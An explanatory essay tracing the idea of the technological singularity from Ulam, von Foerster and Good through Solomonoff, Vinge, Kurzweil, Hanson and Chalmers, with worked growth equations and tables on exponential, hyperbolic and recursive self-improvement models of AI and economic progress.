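# Why talk of the technological singularity faded and returned, and why AI's effect on technological progress is hard to predict

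## What "technological singularity" means

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast or too strange for humans to foresee. The mathematician I. J. Good described one version of it in 1965, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its name, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership in 2005. Their predictions differed, and *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings in the literature, ranging from exponential growth in technology to the point at which accelerating growth begins to slow. Sandberg also noted that some critics wanted to drop the term.

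The term is ambiguous partly because of its origins. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the density in their equations becomes infinite. The centre is surrounded by the event horizon, a boundary that no information can cross from the inside. Some writers on technology use "singularity" to mean a rate of progress that becomes infinite, while others mean something like an event horizon, past which forecasters cannot see.

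### Three claims under one name

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who took part in the debate, sorted the discussion into three schools and distinguished each school's modest core claim from its stronger one.

He called one school "accelerating change". Its core claim is that technology helps people make more technology, so change speeds up and one lifetime's experience is a poor guide to the next few decades. The strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential, that are regular enough to forecast when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil is the school's best-known advocate.

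The "event horizon" school follows Vinge's *What is the Singularity?* (1993). It holds that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once something smarter exists, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because knowing what a smarter mind will do requires being equally smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose next move you could know only if you played as well as it does. The strong form goes too far, because a spectator who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still confidently predict that it will beat an amateur. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took a middle position in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He expected society near a singularity to become incomprehensible to present-day humans, but thought that some of its general features might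 be predictable.

The "intelligence explosion" is Good's scenario, in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, in quick succession. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop is like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to only 0.9 others on average, one initial improvement yields an average of ten in total, counting itself, and the process dies out. At 1.1, the total grows until something outside the loop stops it.

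Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Under the strong event horizon claim, such a forecast is impossible. Under the strong intelligence explosion claim, it is wrong, because progress would outpace the old trend as soon as machines did the research.

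It is quite possible to hold one of these views and reject the others:

- An engineer may expect computing to get cheaper by a steady percentage for decades, with machines remaining tools that people direct and whose effects people can foresee. She accepts accelerating change and nothing else on the list.
- Someone else may expect machine intelligence to rise by the same amount every year, with no acceleration and no self-improvement. It would still pass the human level one day, and he may think the world after that day unforeseeable. Sandberg calls the underlying model a "linear singularity".
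- An economist may see no acceleration in the record of the past fifty years and still expect an intelligence explosion once AI can do AI research. If she also thinks that ordinary economic reasoning will apply afterwards, she rejects the event horizon too.

The economist's position is more common than it may seem. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, concedes that recent decades do little to support a smooth exponential, but notes that many believers expect a break in the trend. This affects what counts as evidence. Long historical series of inventions, population or output can support or undermine the claim of accelerating change, but Sandberg judged that they probably cannot settle anything about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since both depend on an event with no precedent in the data.

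### Growth curves

A single equation covers most of the growth patterns in this debate:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the quantity that is growing, such as computing power or knowledge, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent p describes how strongly the present level of x feeds back into further growth. If p = 0, there is no feedback, and x rises by the same amount each year. If p is between 0 and 1, the yearly gain increases but shrinks as a percentage of x. If p = 1, the percentage stays constant, and growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, the percentage rises as x rises, and growth is hyperbolic.

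Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The first doubling in the table takes ten years in all three cases.

| Level of x | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 to 4 | 14.1 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 4 to 8 | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 8 to 16 | 28.3 years | 10 years | 1.25 years |
| 16 to 32 | 40 years | 10 years | 0.63 years |
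| Total, 1 to 32 | 112.4 years | 50 years | 19.4 years |

In the column for p = 2, the doubling times add up to less than 20 years, however many doublings one includes. The formula therefore passes every finite level before year 20 and has no value at year 20, which makes that point a mathematical singularity. Smaller exponents can also produce one. With p = 1.1 and the same first doubling time, the formula reaches infinity after about 149 years, but with p = 1 it never does.

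Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Hutter thought that the laws of physics probably forbid it. Sandberg compared it to the infinities in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying. Some economists had chosen equations that exclude exponents above 1, reasoning that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg objected to this practice. A model can describe the present well without holding forever, and a hyperbola may fit for a long time before some other factor takes over.

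### Why Kurzweil's curve has no singularity in it

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge about how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions give the equation above with p = 1, whose solution is an exponential curve. The curve is finite at every date and has the same shape at every point.

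He then adds that the resources society devotes to computing also grow exponentially, making the result a double exponential, a curve whose percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is much faster, but it still has no singularity. Suppose the number of completed doublings doubles every ten years, starting from one. The next five doublings take 10, 5.8, 4.2, 3.2 and 2.6 years, which looks a little like the hyperbolic column in the table. But reaching a thousand doublings takes about a century, and the number of completed doublings is still finite at every date.

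Kurzweil knew that any exponent above 1 would produce a singularity. He rejected such an exponent because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he read the historical data as a double exponential. Sandberg spotted a weakness in the derivation, which assumes that the resources for computing grow independently of knowledge. Kurzweil did not really defend this assumption. If better technology makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on computers, the feedback is stronger than he assumed and the equations do produce a singularity.

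The writer Kevin Kelly interpreted the same curves differently. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he pointed out that an exponential plotted on ordinary axes always seems to shoot upwards at its latest point. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity had arrived. On a chart extended by a few decades, the part that had looked vertical looks flat.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, largely conceded the mathematics. He answered that the metaphor referred to an event horizon rather than infinity, and that seeing past the horizon was difficult but not impossible. Growth along a smooth curve can still reach a level that transforms the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then to 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The later doublings, from 10 million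 nodes upwards, looked the same on the chart but had far greater consequences. On this reading, the singularity is a threshold that Kurzweil places on the curve using his own judgement of what counts as transformative.

Kelly's objection holds only for exponential curves. On a hyperbola, the critical date is a property of the curve, so observers in year 0 and year 15 of the p = 2 column both calculate year 20.

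### Recursive self-improvement

Whether p could exceed 1 depends on what happens when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term broadly, for anything from cases where humans still do nearly all the work to cases where AI does everything. The term covers systems that modify themselves, systems that build a separate successor, and loops that fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is only one possible result of recursive self-improvement, so evidence that the loop exists is not in itself evidence of an explosion.

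A simple argument, which Hutter repeats, shows how the loop could make growth faster than exponential. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. This is the halving pattern of p = 2. But the argument assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of research. If each one requires twice as much as the last, the doubling time stays at two years.

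Each trip around the loop also takes time. The Forethought paper calls this the generation time, and it ranges from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the software tools around it, to decades, for a new method of printing chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly separates software, chip technology and chip production, with the longest delays in production because it requires building factories. The equation dx/dt = k·x^p leaves out such delays, because in it every gain feeds back at once. If every trip takes at least, say, a month, then only a finite number of trips fit into any period, each adds a finite amount, and a true singularity is impossible.

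If each trip multiplied capability by the same factor, growth would speed up while the trips were getting shorter, then settle into a new, steeper exponential once they stopped. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as quite plausible, with growth levelling off later. The pace could still be too fast to manage. With a constant tenfold speed-up, for example, growth would still be exponential, but each year would bring a decade's worth of AI progress.

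### Progress in AI, in technology and in the economy

The variable x could stand for progress in AI, progress in technology generally, or economic growth. People who speak of acceleration may mean any of these, and a fast rate in one does not imply a fast rate in the others.

Researchers measure progress in AI mostly by setting tasks and scoring the results. Many benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a system solves. The research organisation METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The choice of scale affects the apparent shape of the curve. Chess programs have Elo ratings, and 400 extra points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points per decade therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. *The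 Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that even an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, and a system could reach it while lacking other abilities, such as creativity or learning on the job.

Technology as a whole has no natural unit. According to More, overall technological change is harder to quantify than change within one sector. Kurzweil could plot the calculations per second that $1,000 buys for computing, but nobody can add that figure to advances in surgery or farming. Economists therefore use a proxy, total factor productivity, which is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and a third of income goes to capital and two thirds to labour. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and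 labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity.

This figure is a remainder, so it also reflects better management, shifts of workers between industries, and measurement error. An invention affects the figure only when businesses use it, and only to the extent that statisticians count what it produces.

Economic growth is the easiest of these rates to define. It is the yearly percentage change in gross domestic product, the market value of all goods and services produced, adjusted for inflation. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while at 30%, a rate often discussed in debates about AI, it would double in under three. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, accepts that 30% is far outside the observed range, but argues that the steady growth of the past 120 years is too short a record to rule it out, because growth sped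 up over the longer run of history.

One of the three rates can rise sharply without another rising as much. If an AI system halves the cost of a task that makes up 1% of all costs in the economy, total factor productivity rises only once, by about half a per cent, however remarkable the system is. Output can also surge without a matching surge in invention. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to replace human workers. Because factories can make machine workers far faster than people can raise children, the time the economy takes to double falls to months, even though the model does not assume that faster economic growth speeds up technological progress.

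## 1958 to 2005: how the prediction was built

The prediction grew out of two lines of thought. Some writers saw that technology or population had been growing faster and faster, and asked where the trend led. Others reasoned about what a machine cleverer than its designers could do, without relying on any trend. The two came together in the 1980s, when the falling price of computers seemed to make it possible to estimate when such a machine could be built.

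### Acceleration without thinking machines

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was friends for 25 years with John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of computing. Ulam's obituary of him, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), describes a conversation about the acceleration of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that history seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

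Ulam's report is one sentence long. It gives no date for the event and no data, and it does not mention machines that think. Ulam also did not explain the metaphor. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small the region you look at, rather than simply climbing towards infinity. If he and von Neumann had this technical term in mind, it suits unpredictability better than infinite speed. Von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?* described a different limit. The industrial revolution had always had new territory to spread into, but in the twentieth century it was running out of room. He saw this as a limit on safety, not on technological progress itself.

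Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois offered data, an equation and a date in 1960. Their subject was population. Standard models of animal populations assume that growth slows as numbers rise, because animals compete for food and become easier prey. The Illinois group thought that people might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition copes better with hazards, so the growth rate should rise with the size of the population:

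dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the number of people, and a and k are constants. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t is the year, K is another constant and t₀ is the year when N becomes infinite. The group collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the best-fitting constants were k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, with a margin of error of five and a half years on t₀.

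Since k is almost 1, the exponent on N is almost exactly 2, which makes the growth hyperbolic. The population doubles each time half of the remaining time before t₀ passes. The formula gives about 1.5 billion people for 1900, 2.8 billion for 1960 and 27 billion for 2020. 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, and the group announced doomsday for Friday, 13 November 2026.

The exact day was a joke, since the prediction's margin of error was too large to support one. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and used the equation to get attention. He and his colleagues wanted people to control population growth, which at the time meant cutting the average family to slightly more than two children.

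The curve fit the population estimates well, and they typically deviated from it by about 7%. The group calculated that Napoleon, with the figures available in his day, could have predicted the same date to within 30 years. The formula did badly outside the range of the data. Extended backwards, it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. It eventually failed for later dates too, because population growth began to slow in the 1960s (Alexander, 2019, *1960*).

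Technology plays only a small part in the original argument. The group inferred from the smooth curve that people had always developed enough technology to feed themselves, and expected this to continue for at least three more generations. Invention is central to Alexander's account, in which more people make more inventions and better technology supports more people. His version is the one that matters for the singularity, because it turns a population curve into a theory of progress. But the data counted only people, not inventions, so the link between population and invention was an assumption.

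### Machines that design machines

The second line of thought began with computers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who remarked in 1951 that machines, once they had started to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good supplied a mechanism. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, said that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The best-known version is that of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

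1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

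Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 requires more than Good's premises provide. The definition compares the machine with people, whereas an explosion requires the machine to design something better than itself. There is a fair argument that it could, since people built the machine and it is a better designer than they are. But the later gains must also not shrink too quickly. Suppose the second machine is 10% more capable than the first, the third 5% more capable than the second, the fourth 2.5% more capable than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but their capability levels off about 21% above that of the first machine.

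Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his argument uses no data or trends. It doesn't establish that the gains would stay as large from one design to the next, or how long each design would take. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess how later ones would work, because machines would design them.

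### Solomonoff's equations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, who had spent decades on the theory of how machines could learn from data, turned the feedback loop into equations and connected it to the price of computers. His model starts when machines can do the work of computer scientists. It has three quantities: c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, in units where the human community is 1; x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1; and R is the yearly spending on AI.

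dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

According to the first equation, the community grows by however much computing power the money buys. According to the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff took the price of computing to halve every four years with the human community alone, which makes the constant A about 0.173. Together, the equations give:

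dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square makes the growth hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending. If R = 1, meaning that one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, c reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

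To put dates on the prediction, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so a community of 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 corresponds to R = 0.1, which would put the infinity about 11 years later, around 2036.

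This schedule covered hardware. The machines would also need a general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff thought researchers might take 1 to 50 years to find. In an afterthought, he added that his price for computing power equal to one brain's might be three to ten times too low, and that a machine matching the whole community could probably be smaller than he had assumed by at least the same factor.

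He did not take the infinity literally either. He expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, and noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling forever. Transistors had replaced vacuum tubes, integrated circuits had replaced transistors, and several new technologies were in sight, but for anything beyond them he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

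Another weak point, which Solomonoff did not discuss, is the second equation's assumption that doubling the community always doubles the rate of improvement. This means each halving of the price takes the same amount of research, whether it is the first or the fiftieth. He had an observed trend in prices, but that alone cannot support the assumption, because it does not show how much research each halving took.

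### The speed argument

The speed argument rests on the same assumption and needs no budget. If AI researchers always need two years of their own working time to double the speed of the computers they run on, each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the one before, and the total is:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

The speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. The arithmetic is correct, but the table shows how much this result depends on every doubling taking the same effort.

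| Doubling | Same effort each time | Effort rises by half each time | Effort doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| Third | 0.5 years | 1.13 years | 2 years |
| Fourth | 0.25 years | 0.84 years | 2 years |
| Fifth | 0.13 years | 0.63 years | 2 years |
| Total of all doublings | 4 years | 8 years | No limit |

A moderate rise in difficulty only delays the infinity. If the effort required more than doubled each time, progress would slow even as the researchers got faster.

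The argument also leaves out manufacturing delays. In the first column, the tenth doubling takes about 34 hours, but faster thinking would not make a chip factory run 500 times as fast.

### Vinge's name and his window

In a 2001 interview included in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The passage gives no date more exact than "soon" and includes no curve of technological progress. As evidence, Vinge, himself a science-fiction writer, said that a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead had to put a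 nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

In the interview, Vinge also explained how he differed from von Neumann. Both expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but von Neumann thought technological progress itself would bring it about. Vinge thought it would come about because technology would create something smarter than people.

Ten years later, in a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030 (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993). He described four ways it might happen: researchers might build an intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up", people might become closely joined to their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his estimate mostly on its steady progress over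 the previous few decades. He conceded that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years, and said this was why he had named specific years.

To get a date from a hardware trend, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing power would match the human brain. Participants at a 1992 workshop that Vinge described disagreed about this. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most expected computers to match it in 10 to 40 years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than was generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes 20 years and a factor of ten billion takes 66. Vinge's window therefore depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. He also expected the software to take longer than the hardware.

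Unlike Good, Vinge described what would happen if his prediction was wrong. If the brain was much more powerful than most people at the workshop believed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine intelligence were right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because chips would become too complex for people to design and no machine would be able to take over the job. The world would have very powerful computers, but they would never become intelligent.

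He said less about why greater intelligence should speed up progress. He saw "no reason" why smarter beings would not create still smarter ones on a shorter timescale, and he compared this to the step from animals to humans. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Smarter beings might outpace humans by a similar margin. Because the analogy rests on one past jump in speed, it makes another large jump believable but does not show that a series of them would follow, each sooner than the last.

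Vinge also doubted that speed mattered most. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. If so, the speed argument applies only to weak superhumanity, and strong superhumanity needs some advance that faster hardware does not provide.

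In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) again assumed that computing would keep improving exponentially for a few more decades, and in a later talk he left his forecast window of 2005 to 2030 unchanged (Vinge, 2010).

### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Kurzweil had far more data than any of his predecessors. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* argued that evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to create the next, so each stage tends to come sooner than the last. His main evidence was a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy over the twentieth century, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Whenever one technology neared its limits, another took over, and the curve if anything became steeper. Kurzweil treated the continuation of this pattern as a law, though Solomonoff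 had earlier called it a faith.

He then applied the law to technology as a whole. He estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives this figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises continuously within each decade, the total is nearer 15,000. The larger problem is that overall progress has no unit of measurement, so the ten-year doubling was a judgement about history, based on much less evidence than the computing chart.

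Kurzweil's two best-known dates are in the book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The first is 2029, by which he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, meaning that a human judge could not tell it from a person in conversation. He estimated that a brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second and that $1,000 would buy this much computing by around 2020. The software would come from scanning the brain and copying its methods, which he thought would take most of the 2020s.

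The second date is 2045, the year Kurzweil set for the singularity. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, which he estimated to be the capacity of ten billion human brains, or roughly the whole human race. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times that capacity every year. He judged that this would be enough to transform human life profoundly.

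The 2045 forecast relies on Kurzweil's claim that the doublings in computing per dollar were speeding up. Going from 10^16 to 10^26 takes about 33 doublings. At one doubling a year from 2020, computing per dollar would get there in 2053. To get there by 2045, it has to double about every nine months on average.

The calculation also assumes that computing capacity is the same as intelligence and that a billionfold increase in intelligence guarantees a transformation. The price chart supports neither assumption. Good's feedback loop has little effect on the calculation, because Kurzweil extended the price curve through 2029 without a sudden break when machines became able to do the engineers' work. The singularity therefore comes sixteen years after a machine matches a human, compared with four years in the speed argument and about eleven in Solomonoff's model.

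## 2005 to 2012: wide attention and the first academic criticism

In 2006, the year after his book came out, Kurzweil founded a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit with the investor Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute. The institute was a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The first summit took place at Stanford University. The event stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008, then alternated between New York and the Bay Area.

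MIRI's *Singularity Summit* reports that the conference regularly drew more than 800 people. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, gave the same figure for the fourth summit, in New York. A weekend ticket cost $498, and the speakers included Kurzweil, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and the philosopher David Chalmers. The New Atlantis (2009) described a mostly male audience of programmers, academics, young entrepreneurs and New Age seekers. In early 2012, Hutter put attendance at close to a thousand. Mic's *Human Immortality* reported only "several hundred" at the seventh summit, in San Francisco that October, but these figures are too rough to show that attendance fell.

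In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California. *The Year Was 2011*, an essay on the period, describes its short programmes and well-connected participants, who learned to think in terms of exponential growth and assumed the transformation was coming. In 2011 TIME put the singularity on its cover, with an essay by Lev Grossman that treated it as a serious hypothesis.

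Some of the coverage was hostile. The science writer John Horgan, who had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 summit, called the event "a revival meeting for the faithful" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. Even at the summit itself, Thiel argued in 2011 that society had entered a period of stagnation. The programmes mixed AI with life extension and brain science, so a full hall did not show how many attendees accepted Good's argument or Kurzweil's dates.

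### Whether progress had sped up

*IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. Two of its contributors, a philosopher and an economist, agreed that recent decades showed little sign of acceleration but drew opposite conclusions.

In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compared his life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% over her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of computing and new reproductive technologies such as the contraceptive pill. He also rejected a popular piece of evidence, a chart of productivity that climbs steeply after 1750. He argued that the climb was not a measure of technology, because capitalism had created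 new markets and divided labour more finely.

He also objected to extrapolation. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits per minute through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected the interfaces to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that making this easier would require knowing much more about how thoughts relate to brain processes. No one could predict from the trend in bits per minute when that knowledge would arrive.

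A reader signing as TomC replied below the online article with a list of dozens of changes since 1957, from the microprocessor to satellite navigation. Neither list settles the matter, because each depends on what its author included and how much weight he gave it. TomC's better reply was that the real question is whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself, which Nordmann said little about.

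In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson cited estimates of world output that showed fairly steady growth from 1950 to 2003, with no visible effect from any particular technology. Over a much longer period, however, he saw a few eras of steady exponential growth separated by sudden jumps to a faster rate.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the era before |
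|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |
| Next era, if the pattern repeats | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60- to 250-fold |

The last row divides 15 years by 250 and by 60. Hanson's article gives "a week to a month", which is shorter than his figures imply. For the first era he used population to stand in for output, assuming that 10,000 early humans became 4 million over two million years. He counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. He suggested that another jump might already be overdue.

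Hanson also thought the next jump would probably need something that could replace human labour in general, because most inventions improve one small part of the economy and leave its growth rate unchanged, while wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines had already replaced people at many tasks, but they had usually raised the value of the work that remained. When machines took over most car assembly, for example, designing cars became more valuable. Hanson thought this could change abruptly if machines came close to human ability at many jobs, because a small further improvement would then let them take over all those jobs at once. His favoured technology was whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's scanned brain, which would supply the cheap, quickly made workers in his growth model.

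The pattern rests on only two jumps. Hanson acknowledged that nobody knew precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution happened, and that the evidence became more speculative further back in time. Without knowing what caused the earlier jumps, nobody can tell whether machine labour would cause another. Steady growth since 1950 would also be expected if no further jump were coming.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), that if the Industrial Revolution counts as a singularity, the singularity may already be over. He pointed to the unpredictable growth of technology in the long nineteenth century, the upheaval in how people lived, and the rise of markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems for processing information. By his reckoning, it ended by 1918. His description fits the looser meanings of "singularity" quite well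 but not Good's, because no machine of that period designed its successor.

### Whether each machine could design a better one

In 2008 and 2009, a panel of AI researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, examined the long-term future of AI, including the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Its chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported in August 2009 that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the many nearer opportunities and problems of using AI. The panel was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity", but the report summarised expert opinion and gave no detailed argument against Good. Some panellists wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely.

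Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, supplied definitions and a formal argument. He wanted opponents to be able to identify exactly which claim they rejected. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

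1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three are true, there will be AI++. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he was much more cautious than Kurzweil. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he believed the main obstacle was software.

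Every premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers listed disasters such as nuclear war, disinclination (people or machines might choose not to continue), and active prevention. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost empty if it allowed for anything that might prevent a singularity. He admitted that resource limits, such as a shortage of energy or computing power, might or might not count as defeaters. If they do, his argument could be sound and the explosion still might not happen.

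Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation to support the first premise. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human designers should be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom questioned this second argument. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence has evolved, so its appearance on Earth does not show that it evolves easily. Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

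The second premise depends on how AI is created. If people can easily improve the method, AI+ should follow soon. Programs and learning algorithms are usually open to improvement, but a more accurate emulation of a brain need not be cleverer than the original. Chalmers's main argument for the first premise relies on brain emulation, so it gives little direct support to the second. He replied that emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large groups, could help find a better method.

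The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold after 49 steps. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if each gain is smaller than the last, as in the example where Good's machines level off at 21% above the first. Chalmers noted that the argument needs the thesis to hold for only one kind of system and perhaps a hundred steps.

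Two years later, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*. By his count, about four fully endorsed a singularity, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. Some critics thought other topics deserved more attention. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it. This is a reasonable answer to the AAAI panel's complaint about priorities, but it does not address the panel's doubts that an explosion was likely.

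The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected more directly that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument specifies a minimum size for every step. He had no proof that every step would be that large, but he argued that small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in what gets designed, and that it would be surprising if evolution had come close to the highest possible intelligence. He was disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the whole argument might depend on it.

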